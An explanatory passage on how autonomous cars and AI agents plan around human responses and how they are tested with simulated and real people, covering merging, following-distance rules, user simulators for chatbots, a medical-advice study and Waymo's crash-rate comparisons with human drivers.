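A self-driving car that needs to change lanes in heavy traffic has a similar problem. If it treats the other cars as moving obstacles with fixed paths, it waits for a gap that may never come. A human driver edges towards the lane, and someone usually slows down to let them in.

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, include that reaction in the plan. Let x be the current situation, u_R the robot car's actions and u_H the human driver's actions. R_R and R_H are scores for how good the outcome is for each of them. The program first works out how the human would respond to any given plan:

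u_H\*(x, u_R) = the u_H that maximises R_H(x, u_R, u_H)

It then chooses its own plan with that response in mind:

u_R\* = the u_R that maximises R_R(x, u_R, u_H\*(x, u_R))

The human's score has to come from somewhere, so the researchers estimated it from driving data with the noisily rational model of human error.

In one example from Sadigh and colleagues, a car that treats a human driver as a moving obstacle merges behind them. A car that plans for the driver's response merges in front, because it predicts that the driver will brake. Cars that planned this way also blocked two lanes to get a driver to move into a third, and backed up slightly at a junction to get a driver to go first, though nobody had programmed either behaviour. A study with human drivers suggested that people responded in the intended ways.

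Merging in front is dangerous if the driver does not brake. Suppose it gains 1 point over merging behind if the driver brakes, and loses 100 if they don't. By the rule at the start of this section, the car should merge in front only if the probability of braking is above 100/101, or about 99%. If a model estimates that probability at 99.9%, merging in front appears to gain 0.9 points on average. But if the true probability is 95%, because one driver in twenty is looking at a phone, the same merge loses 4.05 points on average.

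Trautman had considered this kind of model for crowds, with people responding to whatever path the robot takes. He rejected it because it assumes the robot can fully control the crowd, which would make the robot obnoxious and possibly dangerous. His own method gives neither the robot nor the crowd priority. *SICNav* (2023) adds that roads are much more structured than places where people walk, which usually have no explicit rules about who goes first. Predicting how people will respond may therefore be easier on a road, but a mistake there is likely to do more harm.

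The car can reduce the risk by testing its prediction before it commits. Suppose that 95% of drivers are attentive and would brake for a merging car, while the other 5% would not. The car drifts slightly towards the lane while it still has room to return. Attentive drivers visibly ease off 90% of the time, and inattentive ones do so 5% of the time, by chance. If the driver eases off, the probability that they are attentive rises to

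(0.95 × 0.9) / (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.05) ≈ 0.997

This is above 99%, so the car can merge in front. If the driver doesn't react, the probability falls to 0.67 and the car goes behind. On average, this plan gains about 0.6 points, whereas always merging in front loses about 4. The later journal version, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, includes actions chosen to gather information about a driver in this way. The calculation assumes the first drift is harmless, but a startled driver may swerve.

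### A following distance with a guarantee

A designer can also do without probabilities by stating the worst that another road user might do and choosing actions that are safe even then. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, took this approach at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems. They called it Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Its rule for following another car gives a minimum gap:

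d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max)

Here v_r is the speed of the rear car and v_f is the speed of the front car. The rear car takes time ρ to respond, and in the worst case it accelerates at rate a during that time. It then brakes at b_min or harder. The front car brakes no harder than b_max. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

Suppose both cars travel at 15 m/s (54 km/h), ρ is 0.5 s, a is 3 m/s², b_min is 4 m/s² and b_max is 8 m/s². While the rear car is responding, it covers 7.9 m and speeds up to 16.5 m/s. It needs another 34.0 m to stop. The front car stops in 14.1 m. The rear car must therefore start at least 7.9 + 34.0 − 14.1 = 27.8 m behind.

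If the designer instead assumes that the driver in front never brakes harder than 6 m/s², the front car takes 18.75 m to stop and the required gap falls to 23.2 m. This 4.7 m reduction comes entirely from the milder assumption about the other driver. If that driver brakes at 8 m/s² and the rear car brakes only at its assumed minimum, the rear car hits the stationary front car at about 6 m/s (22 km/h).

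*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to confirm that cars following this rule don't run into the car ahead. But the proof applies only to the model, so it can't show that 8 m/s² is high enough or that the rear car will manage 4 m/s² on ice. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes the broader promise of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety as zero accidents if all cars follow its rules, but human drivers won't always do so. The rule for following distance also covers only the car in front, so a robotaxi that brakes to restore its gap can still be hit from behind.

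When setting a car's following distance, the designer can choose an assumption that is very unlikely to fail, because tyres and brakes limit how fast the car ahead can slow down. Pedestrians have no comparable limit and can step off the pavement at any moment. A car that had to be safe against every possible step would have to drive very slowly down most city streets, so the designer has to assume that people won't do certain things. Ruling out more behaviour lets the car drive faster but weakens the safety guarantee.

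Large safety margins also affect traffic. At 15 m/s, a car covers a gap of 27.8 m in about 1.9 seconds. Another driver may pull into the gap, and the car then has to drop back to open a new one.

Conformal prediction sets the margin from data. The designer measures how far past predictions were from where people went, and draws a zone around each new prediction large enough to have covered, say, 95% of those errors. The method has difficulty with people because the robot's movements change theirs, so errors measured under one plan may not apply to another. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) therefore alternates between planning a path and recalculating the zones for it. The published tests were all in simulation. Even if the 95% holds in practice, it allows for a miss one time in twenty, so it can't replace a worst-case rule where a miss could kill someone.

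### Caution or assertiveness

A designer who has done all this still has to choose how readily the system should go first. The main argument for caution is that an unnecessary wait wastes seconds, while a wrong guess about a pedestrian can kill someone. People on the street also never agreed to take part, and some can't respond as predicted because they are distracted or haven't seen the car. An assertive machine may also save time by delaying others, as the robots did in the study by Stratton and colleagues.

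The argument for assertiveness is that waiting can cause delays and isn't always safe. A stopped car holds up everyone behind it. Trautman and colleagues noticed that a robot standing still is hard to understand, because people can't tell whether it is switched off or waiting for them. Their robot kept turning on the spot to look for a way through, which made its intentions easier to see. Pedestrians may also learn to take advantage of a car that always yields.

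How much weight these arguments deserve depends on how bad a mistake would be. In the rule for going ahead, counting the delay to other people raises G, the gain from going. In the merging example, where a mistake loses 100 points, doubling G from 1 to 2 lowers the required probability only from 99% to 98%. If a mistake loses just 1 point, such as an awkward stop at walking pace, the same doubling lowers it from 50% to 33%. The delay to others can therefore justify inching forward or taking one's turn at a junction, but it does little to justify risking a serious crash.

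Waymo has deliberately made its robotaxis more assertive. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), a Wall Street Journal report, quotes Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, as saying the company wanted its cars to be "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco, and that cars that are too passive become disruptive. He gave the example of a delivery truck stopped in the lane. Traffic law forbids crossing a double yellow line, but it also forbids obstructing traffic. A human driver would go round the truck, and Waymo's cars now do the same.

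One regular passenger told Bindley that she used to avoid taking a Waymo downtown after one got stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car, but that she now has no problem doing so. Another Waymo startled a man on a pedestrian crossing by starting to accelerate as soon as he had passed the front of it. The car may have calculated correctly that it would not hit him, but L should also include the fact that it startled him. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo that had made an illegal U-turn. Ludwick would not discuss individual incidents but said that the cars are designed to respect the rules of the road.

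These accounts are anecdotes and statements from the company. Bindley's report has no crash or delay figures from before and after the change, so it can't show whether the new style is safer or even saves much time overall.

An incident in 2026 illustrates a risk of overtaking slow vehicles. Two police cars were weaving across a Californian motorway to slow traffic because workers were on the road ahead. According to Jalopnik's *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By*, a Waymo tried to pass them in the left lane until they moved across to block it. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that California's regulators banned Waymo's robotaxis from the state's motorways after several incidents, including one like this. Waymo then suspended motorway driving nationwide and recalled its software over problems with closed motorway lanes and junctions where a person directs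 traffic.

Neither account attributes what happened to the more assertive programming, and the car may not have recognised what the police were doing. But going round a stopped delivery truck is right while going round a police roadblock is dangerous, and both look like slow vehicles with free space beside them. A car can therefore be assertive safely only if it can tell why the vehicle ahead is slow.

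## Testing with simulated and real people before release

Any rule for merging, overtaking or giving way depends on an assumption about how people will respond. Designers want to find the wrong assumptions before anyone gets hurt, so they usually test with recordings and simulations first and real people last. These tests differ mainly in what the people in them can do.

| Test | What the other people do | What a good result shows |
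|---|---|---|
| Log replay | Repeat their recorded movements | The policy copes with real traffic as long as it drives much like the original driver |
| Closed-loop simulation | React as a program tells them to | The policy works with people as the program represents them |
| Hand-written test | Do one rare thing on cue | The policy handles that case |
| Trial with volunteers | Respond as they like, usually in an invented task | The policy works with similar people on similar tasks |

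A failure in one of these tests usually points to a fault in the policy. Log replay is the exception, because the test itself can cause the crash.

### Recorded traffic that cannot react

Log replay puts the policy in the place of one car in recorded traffic. It needs few resources, is exactly repeatable, and includes odd human behaviour that a programmer might never think of.

Replaying recorded traffic starts to mislead once the policy does something the recorded driver didn't. Suppose two cars travel at 15 m/s, 20 metres apart, and the policy drives the front one. It detects a child near the kerb and brakes at 3 m/s² for two seconds, slowing to 9 m/s. The recorded driver never braked there, so the car behind keeps going at 15 m/s and hits the policy's car about 4.3 seconds after the braking starts. A real driver who braked the same way one second later would have stayed 14 metres behind.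 The tester therefore records a collision, even though braking may have been the better decision.

A tester who ignores all collisions from behind will miss those caused by the car braking hard for no reason. Replaying recorded traffic can also make a policy look better than it is. If a recorded driver slowed down to let the original car merge, the replay will keep that gap open even for a policy that hesitates so long that a real driver would have lost patience.

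Both kinds of error grow as the policy moves away from the recorded path, so replay is most reliable in the first few seconds. A tester can avoid these errors by leaving the recorded driver in control and checking whether the policy would have made the same choices. But this doesn't show how small errors build up, as they did when Cornelisse and Vinitsky's cloned drivers drove for themselves.

### Simulated road users that react

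In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions change what happens next, including what other people do. The simplest reactive driver is a formula that slows a car when the gap in front of it shrinks, which is enough to prevent the false collision in the example. The result depends on whether simulated people react as real people would, so testers need a way to measure how realistic the reactions are.

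The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public contest that began in 2023, tests how closely simulated traffic matches real traffic. Entrants receive about one second of recorded traffic and simulate the next eight seconds 32 times, step by step, so that each road user can respond to the others. A scoring program then uses the 32 simulations to calculate how probable the real outcome was on measures such as speed, acceleration, distance to the nearest road user, collisions and leaving the road. It combines the results into one score.

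Suppose a recorded car had slowed to 5 m/s after three seconds. If half of the 32 simulated versions were going at about that speed, the real speed gets a probability of about 0.5. If all 32 drove on at 12 m/s, the real speed gets a probability near zero. A simulator that produces the same typical driver 32 times therefore scores badly whenever the real driver did something less typical, so the contest rewards simulators that produce each behaviour about as often as real drivers do.

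However, each recording shows only what actually happened, so the score can't measure how people would have responded to a manoeuvre that nobody made. A simulator could reproduce ordinary traffic very well and still be wrong about what drivers do when a robotaxi cuts in front of them, which the designer of a more assertive policy needs to know.

### Pedestrians who hesitate, hurry and learn

People crossing a road do many things that simple programs leave out. After a long wait, they accept smaller gaps. Some studies find that when two cars are four seconds away, people are more willing to step out in front of the faster one, which is further away. They start to cross, change their minds and go back. On a wide road, they tend to cross in one go when traffic is light and lane by lane when it is heavy.

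In *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*, Wang, Ebel and colleagues (2026) list ten such habits. By their count, the standard walking program in the CARLA driving simulator reproduces three of them, and a "suicidal pedestrian" program built for stress tests reproduces none. Their own simulated pedestrian has human limits. It perceives only some nearby vehicles and misjudges their distance. It reconsiders its movement every 0.3 seconds and takes about another 0.35 seconds to change it. It can stop, walk, run or step back. Training rewards it for crossing quickly and safely, and penalizes waiting and effort.

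Wang, Ebel and colleagues report that all ten habits emerged from training, without being programmed directly. The simulated pedestrian also coped with streets it had not trained on, and further training could adapt it to local customs. Because it matches known habits, it is a harder test for a car than a scripted pedestrian. But a car that does well with it may still do poorly in a particular city, where people may also treat a driverless car differently.

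Simulated pedestrians can also learn alongside the car. Aryan, Raghupathruni and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving Under Pedestrian Behavioral Uncertainty*, trained a simulated car and 12 pedestrians together. Each pedestrian decides whether to cross or wait. Those who cross may use a crosswalk or jaywalk, and the probability of jaywalking depends on a personal trait the car cannot observe. The table shows how often the car hit someone in 500 test episodes.

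| How the car trained | Pedestrians who never wait | Pedestrians who trained with a car |
|---|---|---|
| With scripted pedestrians | 20% | 16% |
| Together with learning pedestrians | 16% | 14% |

The paper's main result is a 30% reduction in the collision rate, from 20% to 14%. But replacing only the pedestrians, with no change to the car, already lowers the rate to 16%. Part of the improvement comes from more careful pedestrians, whom a carmaker can't count on in a real city. This caution was partly built in, because the training gave pedestrians a small reward for waiting when a fast car was near. Joint training also has the same weakness as self-play, since each side gets used to the other. The first column tests the car more fairly because the pedestrians there make no allowance for it, and the collision rate still falls from 20% to 16%.

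Jaywalking accounted for 13% of crossings but 62% of collisions, making a jaywalk about eleven times as likely to end in a collision as a crosswalk crossing. The car averaged 8.1 m/s within three metres of a jaywalker, compared with 5.4 m/s near someone on a crosswalk, so it had often failed to slow down.

Another experiment in the paper makes this harder to interpret. Banning jaywalking cut the collision rate only from 16% to 15%, but the rate should have fallen to about 6% if jaywalking caused 62% of the collisions. The people who would have jaywalked still had to cross somewhere, and the car presumably hit some of them there. When half of all crossings were jaywalks, the rate rose to 28%.

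Aryan and colleagues used a single artificial map and did not compare their pedestrians with real ones. They describe joint training as a way to generate difficult situations and do not claim that real pedestrians share a goal with the car. They use the 14% collision rate, which would be disastrous on a real street, only to compare training methods.

### Writing tests for rare behaviour

Suppose one encounter in a thousand contains something that breaks the policy. A trial of 100 encounters has a 90% chance of missing it, but a million encounters after release would include about 1,000 such cases. Knott, Carroll and colleagues ran into this problem in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021) when they tried to measure how robust agents were by having people play the cooking game Overcooked with them. People differed so much that only a huge trial would have given a clear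 answer.

They borrowed a solution from software engineering. Programmers write unit tests, each of which gives a program one unusual input and checks for the correct output. Knott and colleagues did the same for a cooking partner:

1. List unusual situations, such as a counter full of plates or a partner who has left the keyboard.
2. Turn each one into a position where any sensible player would agree on what to do. For example, if the partner stands still holding a finished soup's plate, the agent should take over the job.
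3. Write several versions with slightly different starting squares, because a learned policy may pass from one square and fail from the next.
4. Play with the trained agents, look for new failures and add tests for them.

Some tests put objects or players in unlikely places. Others give the agent an awkward partner, such as one who stands in front of the onion supply while a spare onion lies on the counter. A third group requires the agent to use memory, because a partner who has left the keyboard looks at first like one who is thinking.

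To check that the tests were reasonable, the researchers gave them to a planning program they had designed by hand. It passed 86% of the tests with unlikely positions, 95% of those with awkward partners and 75% of those that required memory. None of the agents trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65% overall.

Some agents passed more of the tests after training on games that began from positions in recorded human games. But their average score with a separate set of simulated partners stayed the same or fell, so a designer who looked only at the average would have rejected the more robust agents.

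Researchers used a second program to search automatically for failures in Go, but this is harder in a cooperative game. The second program could simply stand at the serving counter so that no partner could score. It would have to be limited to plausible human behaviour, which again requires modelling people. Hand-written tests are also incomplete. Knott and colleagues left out situations where more than one action was sensible, and they warn that even a perfect score would not prove an agent robust. They also trained each agent in only one kitchen, so agents trained in many kitchens might do better.

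### Customers played by people and by language models

Companies that build customer-service chatbots can also choose between testing with simulated and real people. A language model played the customer in the τ²-Bench phone tasks described earlier and in the benchmark's predecessor, τ-bench. Each τ-bench task gives the customer a goal, such as changing a flight or returning an order. The agent looks up the customer's records, follows company policy and makes the change. A program then compares the final database with the expected one and scores the conversation as a success or failure.

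For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 adults in the United States to replace the simulated customers in all 165 τ-bench tasks, 50 about airlines and 115 about shopping. Three different people attempted each task, producing 495 conversations. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent was always OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

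The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose models playing the customer, reaching 77.8% with the easiest ones. Its success rate was below 63.6% with four models trained specifically to imitate users or people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' difficulty in following their instructions. One, for instance, sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. A simulator that makes the agent fail more often is therefore not necessarily more realistic.

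Judging by the transcripts, the general-purpose simulators were easier to serve because they gave more information upfront and were more polite. People wrote three words or fewer in 29% of their messages, compared with 1% for GPT-4o, and used polite words in 15%, compared with 49%. In one task, which involved returning an air purifier, the person gave a name and postcode only when asked, ran into an identification error and wasn't sure which order it was. That conversation took eight turns, while the simulated customer explained everything in full sentences and finished in three. In another task, the agent opened the wrong airline booking. The person bluntly repeated that it was wrong, while the simulated customer apologised and suggested something else.

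Zhou and colleagues compared the simulators using an index from 0 to 100 that averages six measures of similarity to people: writing style, how much information the customer gives, how they ask for clarification, how they react to problems, how often the agent succeeds, and how they rate the agent afterwards. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Models with greater general ability were not reliably better at imitating customers.

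Telling the model to act more like a person did not solve the problem. In a small experiment with 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but expressed twice as much uncertainty as people did, and its score on the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

### A success score that customers dispute

The study's participants also judged whether the agent had completed the task. They considered it successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the program had scored as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that the program had scored as successes. These shares imply that the participants and the program disagreed in nearly half of the 495 conversations.

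The program can be wrong because it accepts only one final database, even if another solution would have satisfied the customer. It also gives the same score for completing a request and for correctly refusing one that company policy forbids. Customers can also be wrong, because they may not notice an incorrect database entry or may be pleased with a refund they shouldn't have received. The overall success rates are similar, about 64% by the program and 68% by the customers, so anyone who saw only the totals would miss the disagreement.

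Using a language model to rate conversations in the customer's place introduces another error. GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations much more favourably than people did, particularly on how human the agent seemed and whether the customer would use it again. But it was slightly stricter about whether the task had been completed.

The human results also have limits. The participants were playing customers and had no real travel plans at stake. Zhou and colleagues also used a language model to screen the conversations and removed those in which people played their role or answered the survey carelessly. Some real customers are careless, so the agent might score below 63.6% with real customers. Earlier audits also found faults in some τ-bench tasks and scoring rules. These faults affect the exact percentages more than the comparison between people and simulators, because both did the same tasks.

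### Which customers a simulator resembles

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (*Lost in Simulation*, 2026) asked whether a simulator represents some groups of people better than others. They chose 18 of the shopping tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels. They set the levels by running every task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer and counting the successes. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then did four tasks each, with GPT-4o still as the agent.

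The agent succeeded in 45.2% of its conversations with US participants and in 50% of its runs with simulated customers on the same tasks. These averages were fairly close because much larger gaps at some difficulty levels partly cancelled out. On the hardest tasks, where the agent had never succeeded with the simulator, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On moderately difficult tasks, where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people. The average gap across difficulty levels was 15.1 percentage points.

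Some of the error on the hardest tasks may come from how the researchers chose them. A task with a true success rate of 20% has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row, so a few of the tasks labelled 0% were probably not that hard, even with the simulator. The labels were also unstable, since 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level when the researchers made the simulated customer less polite and ran them again. More runs per task would separate real differences between people and simulators from chance.

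The US participants were either White speakers of Standard American English (SAE) or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for SAE speakers and 39.4% for AAVE speakers. The difference remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 and over, the success rates were 52.1% for SAE speakers and 33.4% for AAVE speakers, although only 22 AAVE speakers were in that age group.

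The simulator was also less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English, with an average error of 20.3 points, compared with 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English. The simulated success rate of 50% almost equals the agent's real rate with speakers of Standard American English, but is more than 10 points too high for the other group. A company that tested only with this simulator would therefore overestimate how well its agent works for the group it serves worse. The study can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups, because it recruited only White speakers of one dialect and Black speakers of the other.

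Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant. Among people aged 18 to 34, success ranged from 41.0% for US speakers of African American Vernacular English to 49.2% for US speakers of Standard American English, with India, Kenya and Nigeria in between. Giving the simulated customer a typical name and home city from each country reduced its error for India but increased it for Kenya.

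The researchers also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real ones, and decided who was responsible for each failure. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the simulated failures. When the customers were real, they blamed the agent alone for only 24% and the customer alone for 62%, for instance because the customer misunderstood an instruction or completed only part of it. A developer who worked from the simulated failures would spend too much time on the agent's execution and too little on helping customers explain what they want.

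Changing the model that plays the customer also affects the result. Across all 115 shopping tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5, so a company could appear to improve its agent by changing only the simulator.

The 45.2% in this study can't be compared with the 63.6% in the study by Zhou and colleagues because the agents, tasks and participants differed. Both studies used only English, and each tested people with a single agent. Neither concludes that simulators are useless. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare many agents cheaply, then checking the ranking by having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks.

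### Medical knowledge that doesn't reach the patient

Medical advice is a harder case because the person often doesn't know which facts matter. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults written descriptions of symptoms and asked them to imagine having them at home. They had to name relevant medical conditions and choose one of five actions, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants either to use one of three language models or to a control group that used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or a trusted health website. Doctors had agreed on the correct answers beforehand.

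The models also answered the same questions from the full description, without a human user. The table tracks the correct condition from the model to the participant's final answer.

| How often a relevant condition appeared | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model's messages to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

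The first loss occurred because participants left things out or the models misinterpreted what they said. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant began with incomplete information, and in seven of those the participant mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes when two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

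The second loss occurred when people chose among the suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did only slightly better than choosing at random from the models' suggestions. Even when the right condition came up in a conversation, about half or more of the participants did not list it.

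Using a language model made people less likely to name a relevant condition; the control group's odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high. When choosing what to do, the models alone were right 56.3% of the time on average. Participants who used them were right at most 44.2% of the time, which was not detectably different from the control group.

Standard tests would not have predicted this. A model could score above 80% on medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions for which its users scored below 20%. Simulated patients were also misleading. GPT-4o played the patient in 300 conversations and named a relevant condition in 60.7% of them, far more often than people did. Its choices of action were also much too consistent. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and medical case, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose the wrong one. The cases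 that were hard for simulated patients were not the ones where real people struggled to name the condition.

The participants were not ill, and someone with real symptoms might answer questions more carefully or panic. The researchers also collected their data between August and October 2024, using models that newer ones have since surpassed. They expect newer models to do better on medical exams but think it is unclear whether people using those models will also do better. A model that asks better follow-up questions could reduce the first loss, and one that gives a single clear recommendation could reduce the second. Testing either improvement requires real people, because the simulated patients missed the problem.

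### How many people and how many miles

The number of people a trial needs depends on how small a difference the tester wants to detect. Suppose a tester wants to know whether an agent's success rate with people differs from its rate with simulated customers. If the true rates are 63.6% and 77.8%, the number of conversations needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

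Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The result is 7.84 × (0.2315 + 0.1727) / 0.0202, or about 160 people per group if each person has one conversation. Detecting a gap half as large, between 63.6% and 70.7%, would take about 680 people per group.

If each person does several tasks, the tester can recruit fewer people, but each conversation provides less information because one person's results tend to resemble each other. With four tasks per person and a correlation of 0.1 between the same person's results, the number of conversations needed rises by a factor of 1 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.3, to about 205, which takes 52 people.

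These numbers are manageable for a chatbot, where failures are common. Fatal crashes are so rare that the same approach becomes impractical. Take a benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, about the rate on US roads in 2013. If a driverless fleet has a true death rate of r per mile, the probability that it drives m miles without a death is approximately e^(−rm). The company can say with 95% confidence that its rate is below the benchmark only if a fleet at the benchmark rate would have had at most a 5% chance of driving that far without a death:

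m = ln(20) / r = 3.0 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars that averaged 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take about 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. The company would also change its software many times during those years, and miles driven with an old version are weaker evidence about a new one.

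Events more common than fatal crashes take far less driving to measure. To show that something happens less than once every 100,000 miles, a fleet needs to drive only about 300,000 miles without it. Testers can learn a lot from hard braking, near misses and minor collisions before release, if these rise and fall with serious crashes. Simulated miles accumulate much faster, but they can replace real ones in this calculation only if simulated people cause fatal crashes as often as real people do, and in the same ways. A company that wants direct evidence about deaths has to collect most of it after its cars are on public roads.

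## Judging the safety record of driverless cars

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, among drivers, cyclists and pedestrians the company had not chosen or instructed. This is the largest body of evidence on how a learned system behaves among people. Waymo's engineers also write parts of the software by hand, so the record reflects the performance of the whole car, not just its trained policy.

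Raw crash counts are hard to interpret. According to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026), Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024 and 219 in 2025, but it was running far more cars in 2025. Of the 186 crashes there so far in 2026, 82 happened while the Waymo was stopped, and just over 80% caused no apparent injury. Judging the driving requires an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance on the same streets.

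### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo publishes such an estimate on a web page called Waymo Safety Impact. The method works like this:

1. Take the crashes that Waymo has to report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. Keep those in which something touched the Waymo and somebody was hurt or an airbag went off, whoever was at fault.
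2. Take the crashes that police recorded for human drivers in the same areas, leave out motorways, and divide by the miles people drove there.
3. Raise the human injury rate, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes never reach the police. Dividing by 0.68 makes the rate 1.47 times as high. The rates for serious injuries and airbags stay uncorrected.
4. Weight the human rate by district, so that the places where Waymo drives most count most.

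The crash rates for Waymo and for human drivers both count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, each has crashed once in 100 miles, although there was only one crash in 200 miles of driving. Using the rate of one crash per 200 miles for people would make a Waymo that crashed once in 100 miles look twice as bad as a human driver with the same record.

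| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 85–97% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injury crash with a motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 82% | 64–92% |

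The intervals are calculated from the crash counts. A fleet that had three serious crashes could plausibly average anything from 0.6 to 8.8 over that distance, which is 85% to 99% below the human figure of 58. This treats the human rate as exact, so the intervals account for chance but not for errors in the benchmark. For example, the 32% correction is a national estimate that may not suit every city. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

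Waymo's researchers have also published the method in peer-reviewed papers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) applied it to the first 56.7 million miles and found that Waymo did significantly worse than people in none of the 11 crash types. The biggest gain was at junctions, where Waymo's rate of crashes that set off an airbag was 91% lower than the human benchmark, with an interval of 76% to 98%.

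### A count by outsiders

One obvious objection is that Waymo is assessing its own safety record. Waymo replies that federal rules oblige it to report the crashes, that the data are public and that anyone can repeat the calculation. *Rise of the machines* (2026) offers a more useful check, a separate count by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US car insurers fund. The paper is a preprint submitted to a journal.

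Waymo's injury benchmark adds the crashes that people don't report. Teoh and colleagues instead removed the robotaxi crashes that a person wouldn't have reported. They read descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' cars between 2021 and 2024, and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police. At least two of the three researchers had to agree on each answer. They answered yes or maybe for 22% of the crashes. Of these, 64 involved a Waymo with no human driver.

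Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower (ratio 0.32, interval 0.25 to 0.40). Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure of 82%.

The agreement is weaker in individual cities. In San Francisco, Waymo's rate for all reportable crashes was only 35% lower. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure is based on two crashes.

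San Francisco is also where the two benchmarks differ most. Teoh and colleagues put the human injury rate there at 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 6.71. Correcting for unreported crashes would raise the lower figure only to 1.87. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from geography, because Teoh and colleagues counted the whole urban area and Waymo gave most weight to the dense streets where its cars mostly drive. If that weighting were completely wrong, Waymo's 0.67 injury crashes per million miles would still be about 64% below the human rate, instead of 90%. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the correction for unreported crashes accounts for nearly all of the difference.

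Teoh and colleagues still had to rely on Waymo for its mileage, since no federal rule requires companies to report it. Other robotaxi companies publish little or nothing, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. Trends are also hard to interpret. The Los Angeles Times reports that Waymo had about 57 crashes per million miles in 2023 and fewer than six in 2026, but part of that fall is probably due to NHTSA no longer requiring reports of many trivial contacts since June 2025.

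### What the rates leave out

Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in five urban areas that get little snow. It excludes motorways for both Waymo and human drivers, which keeps it fair, but the result doesn't carry over to motorways or to winters in Boston. The streets each drove on may also differ in ways that neither benchmark captures. In the sample that Teoh and colleagues studied, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or lower, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Police had not recorded the limit for nearly a quarter of the human drivers' crashes, though. Waymo also had a larger share of its crashes in the dark. We can't tell whether these differences helped or hurt Waymo in the comparison without knowing how many miles each side drove in each condition.

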